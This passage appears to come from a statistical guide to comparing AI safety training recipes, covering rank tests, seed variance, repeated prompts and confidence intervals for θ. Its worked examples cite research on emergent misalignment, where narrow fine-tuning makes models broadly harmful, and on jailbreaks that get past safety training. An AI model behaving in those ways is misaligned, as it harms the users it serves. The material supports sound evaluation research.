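Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, compared four versions of OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters. These were the base model, one trained to imitate preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning, SFT), one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, DPO), and one trained with SFT and then DPO. Each version answered the same 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts, and a reward model scored the answers, typically between −10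 and +3. The base model had the widest spread and the lowest medians in the box plots.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, harmful prompts | −3.60 | −3.52 | −3.58 | −3.68 |
| Share scoring −3 or more, harmful prompts | 42% | 48% | 36% | 44% |
| Mean reward, ordinary prompts | −2.89 | −1.32 | −2.35 | −1.15 |

On the harmful prompts the means hardly differ, and they don't rank the versions in the same order as the shares of responses above the threshold. DPO has a higher mean than the base model but a smaller share, while SFT + DPO has a lower mean and a larger share. Neither could happen if the distributions differed only by a shift. However, these reversals depend on differences of three responses and one response out of 50, so they could easily be chance. Pant reports that some of the base model's responses were empty or irrelevant and received very low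 rewards, so part of its wide spread reflects failure to answer rather than harmful answers. Pant gives no standard deviations, so we don't know how much the spreads differ.

Much larger differences appear in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, collected 50 or 100 responses to each of 24 questions from three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge model scored them for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Four of the questions give an idea of the range (mean ± standard deviation):

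| Question | Pre-trained | Instruct | Instruct, then insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your one wish? | 89.8 ± 21.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 32.3 |
| How can I make a quick buck? | 86.6 ± 18.4 | 97.1 ± 4.1 | 79.8 ± 32.2 |
| I've had enough of my husband | 67.9 ± 23.1 | 99.1 ± 1.0 | 93.7 ± 12.5 |
| Tell me three thoughts | 96.4 ± 5.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.2 ± 3.7 |

The instruct version, which has had the usual training to follow instructions safely, has a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation than the pre-trained version on all 24 questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code reverses both changes on all 24, and the standard deviation at least triples each time. (Two of the pre-trained figures for other questions must be misprints. A mean of 99.95 on this scale allows a standard deviation of about 2.2 at most, and the table has 5.24.)

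On the wish question, the fine-tuned version's distribution must also be lopsided. A symmetric distribution with a mean of 77.8 would have to lie between 55.6 and 100, so its standard deviation could not exceed 22.2, but the actual figure is 32.3. For example, 68% of responses at 100 and 32% at about 31 would fit both the mean and the standard deviation. Both versions would then have a median of 100, but the fine-tuned version's θ against the instruct version would be only 0.34.

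*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) plots distributions that fit this pattern. The researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model 44 questions, ten times each, and had a judge score the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). More than 95% of the original model's answers counted as aligned. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of the answers scored below 3. Fine-tuning added a large group of very bad answers to the good ones that remained, rather than shifting the whole distribution down by a few points.

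These are extreme comparisons, since the researchers set out to damage the model. Two candidate safety recipes will usually differ less. Full distributions for production models seem to be rare. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) comes close by breaking down responses by severity of harm for both experimental and production models. Its new training method, which rewards safe and helpful answers instead of outright refusals, moved responses from more severe categories to less severe ones. Most of the comparisons above also rest on a single training run per recipe, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

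### What the measuring scale contributes

Different judges can give the same responses very different score distributions. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judge models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two of OpenAI's open models used a broad part of the scale, whereas two Qwen models usually gave scores close to 10. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which judges instead avoided both ends of the scale.

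The shape of the rewards can also depend on the reward model. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) examined the rewards for each prompt across four language models and three reward models, and found mostly smooth distributions with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rewards were skewed to the left on the vast majority of prompts under one reward model, but much less so under the other two. For the other three language models, the choice of reward model made little difference to the skewness. When *ENCORE* (2025) had one safety dataset rated against ten safety rules, the distribution of ratings also changed from rule to rule.

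Some of these differences amount to a rescaling, which replaces each score s by h(s), where h is an increasing function. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so ranks, U, θ and the p-value don't change. It also applies h to the quantiles, so a median of m becomes h(m). (With an even number of scores, the usual average of the middle two can deviate slightly from this.) The quantile difference keeps its sign, but its size can change. The difference in means can even change sign, as taking square roots of six invented scores shows.

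| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 16, 25, 36 | 1, 25, 64 |
| Mean | 25.7 | 30.0 |
| Square roots | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 8 |
| Mean of the square roots | 5.0 | 4.7 |

B has the higher mean on the first scale and the lower mean on the second, and its scores change from right-skewed to left-skewed. The medians are equal on both scales, and B wins 4.5 of 9 pairs on both. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) deliberately used a change of scale to create heavy tails. It applied an order-preserving power function to the rewards because open reward models often have fairly light tails on familiar prompts.

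Whether a rescaling is harmless depends on whether the units mean anything. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer a response with reward r to one with reward r′ is 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r′))). The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for one prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. For this reason, Raman and colleagues treat reward values as meaningful mainly relative to each other.

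This arbitrary zero causes a problem that ranks don't solve. Ranks stay the same when all the scores are rescaled in the same way, but they can change when each prompt's scores are rescaled differently. Suppose A scores 0 and B scores 1 on each of two prompts, so B wins all four pairs. If the reward model added 10 to every score on the second prompt, A's scores would be 0 and 10 and B's would be 1 and 11, so B would win only three of the four pairs. B is still better on both prompts, but the pooled test also compares responses to different prompts, which the reward model was never trained to do.

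Short scales cause a different problem, because rounding turns different scores into ties. If a judge gave 25 to everything in the table at or above 25, A would have 16, 25 and 25, and B would have 1, 25 and 25. B's share of wins would fall from 4.5 to 4 out of 9, because its best response would no longer score higher than A's best. The number of ties depends on the judge as well as the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale and another only three. Paulo and colleagues avoided most ties by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each.

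Applying the same increasing function to every reward doesn't change the result of the Mann–Whitney test, so the two distributions don't have to differ by a pure shift on the scale that a team reports. It is enough if some such function would make one a shifted copy of the other. Hart's hospital patients are roughly such a case, since doubling every survival time is a pure shift on a logarithmic scale. Unequal spread alone therefore doesn't rule out reading the test as a test of medians. That reading does fail if the distributions cross, as in the square-root example, because no increasing function can uncross them. It also fails if the two runs reach a reward ceiling at different rates.

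Safety training is likely to make rewards differ in spread and shape, and a judge with a low score ceiling makes this even more likely. Published measurements vary too widely to give a default value for the ratio of spreads or the skewness, so a team has to measure both on its own scores and plot the two cumulative distributions together to see whether they cross.

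## What counts as one observation when two recipes are compared?

The error rates above assume that every score is an independent observation. This is rarely true when a team compares two recipes. Each training run produces a model that gives one or more responses to each of many prompts, and a team can run each recipe once or many times. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and so do responses from the same run. The number of observations therefore depends on what the team wants to claim.

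*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers independently sample or manipulate. The units are the prompts if the claim is that two particular models differ, but the training runs if the claim is that one recipe is better than another. Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication.

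We also have to decide what belongs to the recipe and what to the run. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a recipe fixes the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a policy on which sources of randomness may vary. The seed determines the rest, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters.

### Why more responses don't help

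Suppose two recipes are equally good on average, but each run's average reward depends partly on its seed. Let τ be the standard deviation of the run averages, measured in units of the standard deviation of scores within a run. With one run per recipe and n independent responses from each, the difference between the two averages has variance 2τ² + 2/n in these units. More responses shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The Mann–Whitney test allows only for the second. If the scores are normally distributed, the true variance of its estimate is about 1 + 0.95nτ² times the assumed one, which gives these false rejection rates:

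| Responses per run | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 16% |
| 300 | 14% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 49% | 72% |

Most of these rejections are correct that the two models differ, but they are wrong as conclusions about the recipes. A t-test has almost the same error rates, and a perfectly calibrated test of medians would too, because no analysis of two runs can show how much a third would have differed.

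### How much the seed changes safety results

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the data. A Mann–Whitney test that treated these two sets of 440 results as independent would give a p-value of about 0.001, even though both runs used the same recipe.

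That p-value exaggerates the typical problem because it comes from comparing the best and worst of five runs in the most variable setting. Chance in generating the responses also contributes to the gap of 0.09, but its standard deviation for a score of this kind is at most about 0.02, so it alone would rarely produce a gap that large among five runs.

A larger model showed a similar effect on a different task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Its accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They compared the range of 7.7 points with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, and concluded that training variance was roughly twice as large. That compares a range with a margin of error. If the ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation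 is 4.4 points across runs and 1.7 points from sampling, a ratio of about 2.5. But three runs are too few to estimate the training variation precisely, and the 95% interval for its standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The figure is for accuracy and doesn't carry over to every measure, since the language in which the model reasoned hardly changed between seeds.

The most detailed evidence on safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each, and gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers then correlated the models'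 non-refusal rates across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise.

| The two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| the same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work depends mostly on the individual pretraining run, while how often they work depends more on the pretraining dataset. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model trained on each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the averages of all six models per dataset.

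A team that compares two safety recipes on one base model avoids the variation between pretraining runs, but its conclusion applies only to that base model. The variation from the safety-training seed remains. A single model's average had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its dataset's average. If the variance splits as above, the safety-training seed alone contributes about 2 points, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.04, close to the first column of the table of false rejection rates.

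Seed effects were similar or smaller in other experiments. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the success rate of attacks had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes at several stages of training. The seeds differed by at most 4.1 points in how often the model refused political requests and 8.0 points in how often it refused harmless ones. Two runs of one configuration in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) differed by eight points in harm score, but much of that may be sampling noise because there were only ten prompts. The seed could therefore easily explain a difference of three points between two recipes, but it would be unlikely to explain a difference of 30.

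Repeated runs of the same recipe can also split into successes and failures. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, many times on 2,000 examples of a hallucination-detection task. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, some of them close to guessing. If two equally good recipes each fail this often and each is run once, one will fail and the other succeed 32% of the time. A team that trains three runs of one recipe has a 51% chance of seeing no failures.

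### What a few runs can show

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its mean reward, and compare those numbers. A team with three runs per recipe then has six observations. The exact Mann–Whitney test gives its smallest p-value when every run of one recipe scores higher than every run of the other. This happens in two of the 20 possible arrangements, one in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

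| Runs per recipe | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per recipe, a two-sided test can never reject at the 5% level, however large the difference. *Values for the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon Test*, a table of critical values, leaves the entry for three against three blank for this reason. A one-sided test can just reach 0.05, provided the team chose the direction in advance. If the baseline recipe already has many runs, fewer new ones are needed. In a two-sided test, two new runs can reach 5% against eight old ones, but a single new run requires 39 old ones.

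With four runs per recipe, the test can reject but is unlikely to, because it rejects only if the two groups don't overlap at all. Suppose each run of B has an 80% chance of beating every run of A, and otherwise falls below all of them. All four of B's runs will beat A's only 41% of the time, so the test will usually miss B's advantage. A rejection is evidence about θ for runs, the chance that a new run of B has a higher average reward than a new run of A. Comparing the medians of the runs raises the same difficulties as comparing the medians of the responses.

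A t-test on six run averages can give a p-value below 0.05, but it relies on those averages being roughly normal, which three runs per recipe are too few to check. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three scores, two near 76 and one near 69, give some reason to doubt it. Using their estimated standard deviation, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either number of runs.

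Some teams pair runs that use the same seed number. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) did this with four seeds, and points out that a two-sided sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive, can't reach the 5% level even if all four differences are in the same direction. The smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, compared with 0.029 for the unpaired test. Pairing is worth this higher minimum only if runs with the same seed resemble each other. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The correlation among the resulting models and the original was 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds. Reusing a seed may help more in short fine-tuning runs, but a team would have to check.

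### When both models answer the same prompts

Teams usually give both models the same prompts, which violates the Mann–Whitney test's assumption that the two samples are independent. If a hard prompt lowers both models' scores, its effect largely cancels in the comparison. With one response per prompt, the test then overestimates the variance and rejects too rarely. With many responses per prompt, it can reject too often, because extra responses to the same prompt add little information about how the models would compare on new prompts.

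To see how these effects combine, divide the variance of a score into three shares that add up to 1. Let P be the share due to prompt difficulty that affects both models equally, I the share due to one model being unusually good or bad on a particular prompt, and E the share due to chance between responses. With K responses per prompt from each model, the difference between the two averages has

KI + E

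times the variance that an analysis of independent scores assumes. If P is 0.4, I is 0.1 and E is 0.5, this ratio is 0.6 for one response per prompt, 1 for five and 2.5 for twenty. The false rejection rate is then about 1%, 5% and 22%. So a test that ignores the prompts may happen to be right with five responses per prompt and badly wrong with twenty.

Corrections that consider only the resemblance between responses can overstate the problem. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), eight versions of Google's Gemini models gave 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, and the usual formula converts this into a design effect:

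1 + (m − 1) × 0.171 = 5.15,

where m is the average number of responses per prompt, about 25. Dividing 8,830 by 5.15 gives an effective sample of about 1,716. This applies to an overall average, but much of the prompt effect cancels when the models share prompts. A statistic comparing three generations of the models was 294 when the analysis treated the responses as independent, and 243 when it compared the generations within prompts. Dividing the first figure by the design effect would have left only 57.

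Testing both recipes on the same prompts helps if the analysis compares them prompt by prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For the median pair, basing the calculation on the differences within each question reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

### Differences within prompts

To use the pairing, an analyst averages each model's responses to a prompt and subtracts A's average from B's. This leaves one difference per prompt. Here are five prompts scored from 0 to 100:

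| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Run B | 52 | 64 | 76 | 88 | 50 |
| Difference | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | −40 |
| Rank of its size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mean falls by 4, from 70 under A to 66 under B, and the mean of the five differences is also −4, because the mean of paired differences always equals the difference in means. The median falls by 6, from 70 to 64, but the median of the differences is +4, so B improves on most prompts.

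Pairing also changes what a "win" means. B scores higher on four of the five prompts. But θ compares answers to different prompts as well, and B wins only 10.5 of the 25 pooled pairs, so θ is 0.42.

The usual rank test for paired data is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which some guides to model evaluation recommend. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In the example this sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, out of a possible 15. If the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference, and the p-value is the share of the 32 possible sign patterns that give a sum at least as extreme as 10.

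Five prompts are too few for the test to reject the null hypothesis, but if each of these five differences occurred on 20 of 100 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.014 in B's favour. B's mean and median would both be lower than A's, and B would score 40 points below A on a fifth of the prompts. The test gives these large losses the highest ranks, but the ranks don't reflect that each loss is five times the largest gain.

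The signed-rank test isn't generally a test of the median difference either. Suppose that, of 25 prompts, one has the same reward under both recipes, twelve get worse by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 points, and twelve improve by 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 24 points. The median difference is zero, but the improvements have all the higher ranks, so their ranks sum to 222 against 78, and the p-value is about 0.04. As *The robusTest package* explains, the test concerns the median of D₁ + D₂, the sum of the differences on two randomly chosen prompts. That median is zero whenever the differences are symmetric around zero, so under symmetry the test is a valid test of both the median difference and the mean difference, but without symmetry it may be neither.

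If two models have the same distribution of responses to every prompt, the differences between their rewards are symmetric about zero. The signed-rank test is therefore valid, like the Mann–Whitney test, for the null hypothesis that the models don't differ at all.

*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* shows how quickly the signed-rank test's errors can grow with sample size when the paired differences are not symmetric. In simulations with skewed differences whose mean was zero, the test rejected the null hypothesis of a zero mean difference 12% of the time with 50 pairs, 63% with 500 and 100% with 5,000, whereas the paired t-test stayed between 5% and 6%. These figures are not error rates for a test of medians, because skewed differences with a mean of zero generally have a nonzero median. The paper also examined 53,703 pairs of search systems and found far more skewness than symmetric differences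 would produce. Safety recipes that help slightly on most prompts and fail badly on a few would produce the same kind of asymmetry.

The differences also have to be independent, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* stresses. Twenty pairs of responses to one prompt don't count as twenty independent differences. An analyst can get an interval for the median difference without assuming symmetry. *The robusTest package* describes one that uses only the sorted differences. With 300 prompts, the 95% interval runs from the 133rd difference to the 166th. This interval is for the median of the differences, not for the difference in medians.

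### Resampling whole prompts and whole runs

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle grouped scores for almost any target quantity. To compare two particular models on 300 prompts, the analyst draws 300 prompts with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, the analyst includes all of both models' responses to it. The analyst then calculates the difference in means, medians or tail rates, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form an approximate 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual responses instead would ignore both the pairing between the models and the similarity of responses to the same prompt.

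Reworded versions of a prompt belong in the same group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. This reduced one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 groups, and another set of 670 responses to 52 groups.

For a claim about recipes, the analyst also has to resample the runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a procedure that resamples training seeds and test examples together. If each method's results are laid out in a table with one row per question and one column per run, the procedure draws the same rows from both tables but draws the columns separately for each method. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) applied the same idea with five seeds per method.

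This two-level bootstrap can make the interval too wide or too narrow. If most of the noise is specific to one run on one prompt, the interval is too wide, because resampling both runs and prompts counts that noise more than once. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) identifies this case and favors basing the main decision on a test with one score per run, with the bootstrap only as supporting evidence.

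With few runs, the interval tends to be too narrow. Resampling k run averages shrinks the estimated variance of their mean by a factor of (k − 1)/k, so with three runs the part of the standard error that comes from the seeds is about 18% too small. The usual cut-offs also don't account for how imprecise a variance estimate from three runs is. Methods that estimate standard errors from whole groups have a similar weakness, and *GYROval* (2026) reports that their false rejection rate is 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. With one run per recipe, resampling returns the same run every time, so the interval reflects only variation in the prompts and responses.

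## Can a corrected rank test answer the question?

A team that wants to use ranks can replace the Mann–Whitney test with the Brunner–Munzel test, published in 2000. It keeps the same estimate of θ but uses a standard error that remains correct in large samples when the runs differ in spread or shape, so it avoids the false rejections that unequal spread causes. The corrected test still estimates θ rather than a difference in medians, so it is useful only if the team wants to know θ.

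### Reasons to want θ

People choosing between two models often want to know which one's response would usually score higher. θ comes close to measuring this, and reinforcement learning researchers report the same quantity as the "probability of improvement". A reader can understand "B scores higher 56% of the time" without knowing the reward model's units.

The result of a comparison of means can depend on the units. Karch's example is a therapy trial with 10,000 patients in each group and four possible outcomes.

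| Outcome | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 20% | 15% |
| Slight improvement | 30% | 35% |
| Substantial improvement | 30% | 35% |
| Free of symptoms | 20% | 15% |

If the analyst numbers the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4, both groups have a mean of 2.5, and Welch's t-test gives a p-value above 0.999. If the analyst numbers them 0, 2, 3 and 4, the means are 2.30 for the control group and 2.35 for the treatment group, and the p-value is 0.005. θ is ½ either way, because the numbering doesn't change the order of the outcomes. A team faces the same arbitrary choice when it wants to average a judge model's labels of "harmful", "borderline", "acceptable" and "good".

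Extreme scores also have limited influence on θ. Suppose one of B's 300 responses scores below everything from A, and a fault in the reward model changes its score from −5 to −500. B's mean falls by 1.65 points, but the estimate of θ stays the same. Changing a single response moves that estimate by at most 1/300.

### The Brunner–Munzel test step by step

*Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) shows how to calculate the whole test from a table of wins. Oku's example has five scores from each run. Each entry in the table is 1 if B's score is higher than A's, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if B's score is lower.

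| | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 6 | B: 8 | B: 9 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A: 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A: 4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A: 4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A: 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Column average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |

The average of all 25 entries, 0.74, is the estimate of θ. The row and column averages show where each score falls among the scores of the other run, and statisticians call them placements. (Software usually gets them from ranks. B's score of 6 has rank 7 among all ten scores and rank 3 within its own run, so it beats 7 − 3 = 4 of A's five scores.)

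The next step is to calculate the variance of the placements separately for each run. Here it is v_A = 0.053 for A's five scores and v_B = 0.088 for B's. With m scores from A and n from B, the test statistic is

W = (estimate of θ − ½) / √(v_A/m + v_B/n),

which comes to 0.24/0.168 = 1.43.

Oku explains the standard error by imagining that one of A's scores is redrawn while the other nine stay the same. Only one row of the table changes, and the variation among the existing rows shows how much that row is likely to change. Repeating this for every score and adding the variances gives v_A/m + v_B/n.

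With so few scores, v_A and v_B are themselves uncertain. The analyst therefore compares W with a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails are, equal

(v_A/m + v_B/n)² / [(v_A/m)²/(m − 1) + (v_B/n)²/(n − 1)].

In the example this is 7.5, and the two-sided p-value is 0.19. Welch's t-test uses the same formula with the variances of the raw scores.

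The correction gets the variance right in the extreme case from earlier, where run A always scores close to 6 and run B scores far above or far below 6 equally often. All of A's scores have the same placement, so v_A is zero. B's placements are all 0 or 1, so v_B is about ¼ and the estimated variance is about 1/(4n). With 1,000 responses from A and 20 from B, the Brunner–Munzel test rejects only if at least 15 of B's 20 scores are on the same side of 6. Its false rejection rate is therefore 4.1%, compared with 26% for the Mann–Whitney test.

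### The permutation version

For samples of fewer than about ten scores, Karch recommends a permutation version of the test. The analyst calculates W, then shuffles the scores between the two runs several thousand times, recalculating W each time with a new estimate of θ and a new standard error. The two-sided p-value is twice the share of shuffled W values that are at least as extreme as the observed W in the same direction.

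The exact Mann–Whitney test also shuffles the scores, but it doesn't divide the estimate of θ by a standard error. The shuffled estimates therefore vary as if both runs followed a mixture of the two distributions, and their spread is generally wrong for the real runs. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains how dividing by a standard error, which is called studentization, fixes this. When θ is ½, the studentized statistic has approximately the same normal distribution under the mixture as it does for the real runs, so the shuffled values give the right comparison.

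*Asymptotically valid and exact permutation tests based on two-sample U-statistics* (Chung and Romano, 2016) proves that studentization works for a broad class of statistics, including the Mann–Whitney statistic. If the two distributions are identical, the studentized test keeps its exact error rate at any sample size. If they differ but θ is ½, its false rejection rate approaches 5% as the samples grow.

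Chung and Romano showed that the uncorrected Mann–Whitney test is invalid even for the null hypothesis θ = ½, because its false rejection rate need not approach 5% as the samples grow. The common defence that the test works properly if the null hypothesis is stated this way, without mentioning medians, is therefore wrong. Nor can an analyst safely conclude from a rejection that θ is above ½. With the studentized test, that conclusion is justified in large samples.

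### Error rates and power

Nowak and colleagues compared several estimates of the variance in small samples, including the placement formula of the Brunner–Munzel test and Perme and Manevski's estimate, which is slightly larger. For both, Nowak and colleagues calculated the degrees of freedom as if each sample had two fewer scores. The table shows some of the false rejection rates when θ is exactly ½.

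| Scores | Size of narrower sample | Size of wider sample | Mann–Whitney | Placement formula | Perme–Manevski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread ratio 3 | 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Normal, spread ratio 3 | 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Normal, spread ratio 5 | 75 | 15 | 17.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Normal, spread ratio 5 | 7 | 7 | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Five-point scale | 75 | 15 | 12.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
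| Five-point scale | 15 | 75 | 1.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

Both corrections remove nearly all the error once each sample has 15 scores. Nowak and colleagues preferred Perme and Manevski's formula, but with hundreds of responses per run the choice makes no practical difference. An unbiased estimate of the variance did slightly worse than either. With 15 scores from each of two identical normal distributions, it falsely rejected 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the placement formula and 5.0% for Perme and Manevski's. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) offer an explanation in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*. When there are no ties, the placement formula overestimates the variance a little, which partly offsets the test's tendency to reject too often in small samples.

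The permutation version still rejects slightly more often when the smaller sample has the wider spread. At a spread ratio of 3, it rejected 5.5% of the time with 45 scores in the narrower sample and 15 in the wider one, and 4.3% of the time with the sizes swapped.

Karch used simulations that met the Mann–Whitney test's assumptions to check whether the Brunner–Munzel correction greatly reduces power, the chance of detecting a real difference. On average, the two tests' power differed by 1.4 percentage points. The Brunner–Munzel test had up to 4 points more power with symmetric distributions, and the Mann–Whitney test had up to 10 points more with skewed ones. Karch concluded that the Mann–Whitney test had an advantage only when the data were skewed and the samples unequal in size.

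Safety rewards are often skewed, and a baseline often has far more scored responses than a new run, so this exception could apply to a team comparing recipes. But the comparison assumed that the two distributions would be identical if there were no difference to detect. Safety training often changes spread and shape, so few teams could rely on that assumption. Karch recommends the Brunner–Munzel test by default and advises against first testing the data to decide which rank test to use, because this distorts the chosen test's error rates.

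The Brunner–Munzel test is less reliable at strict significance levels. Schüürhuis and colleagues found that in small samples it rejects clearly too often at the 0.5% level. A team would use that level if it compared ten new recipes with a baseline and divided the usual 5% equally among the ten tests.

Comparisons of whole training runs need more care because the samples are tiny, and studentization can't make up for that. If all three runs of one recipe beat all three runs of the other, every placement within a group is the same, so the estimated variance is zero and W is undefined. Oku mentions small positive values that an analyst can substitute. With three runs per recipe, they give W = 3.18 with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.03, which is misleadingly low because the exact p-value is still 0.1.

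### A confidence interval for θ

The simplest 95% interval is the estimate of θ plus or minus the standard error times the cut-off from the t distribution. In Oku's example, this gives 0.74 ± 2.33 × 0.168, or 0.35 to 1.13. The upper limit is impossible because θ is a probability. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert the limits back, which gives 0.34 to 0.94. However, the converted interval can disagree with the Brunner–Munzel test about whether ½ is a plausible value.

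Schüürhuis and colleagues designed a test and an interval that always agree, which they call the C² method. They start from the fact that the variance of the estimate can't exceed θ(1 − θ)/k, where k is the size of the smaller sample. They estimate the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum, and assume that the fraction would be the same for other values of θ. The 95% interval then contains every θ for which

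(estimate − θ)² ≤ 3.84 × q × θ(1 − θ),

where q is the estimated variance divided by estimate × (1 − estimate). These limits can't fall outside 0 and 1, and the interval excludes ½ exactly when the C² test rejects.

In simulations with normal scores and equal spreads, the simple interval contained the true θ less than 92.5% of the time once θ was above about 0.8. The C² interval stayed above 92.5% until θ reached about 0.85 with equal sample sizes and 0.9 with unequal ones. The two tests had nearly the same power. Schüürhuis and colleagues recommend the permutation version instead when a sample has fewer than 15 scores. They also found that the C² test rejected slightly too often in small samples of very skewed scores on a five-point scale, where most scores fell into one or two categories. A judge that gives nearly every response the top mark would produce such scores.

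In large samples, the choice of interval hardly matters unless θ is close to 0 or 1. For the European survey on feeling depressed, Karch reports an interval for θ of 0.547 to 0.560, stated from the women's side. This is more informative than the p-value, which shows only that θ is very unlikely to be ½.

If every score from B exceeds every score from A, the estimate is 1 and the simple interval shrinks to a single point. The C² method then uses the maximum possible variance, and its interval runs from k/(k + 3.84) to 1. With three training runs per recipe (k = 3), that is 0.44 to 1. Three runs is well below the recommended 15, but this wide interval represents their uncertainty more fairly than a single point does.

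All of these intervals assume independent scores, so they don't apply directly when both models answer the same prompts. *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (2018) describes Munzel's paired version of the Brunner–Munzel test, for data with one score from each model on each prompt. Its permutation form randomly swaps the two models' scores within each prompt, instead of shuffling all the scores together.

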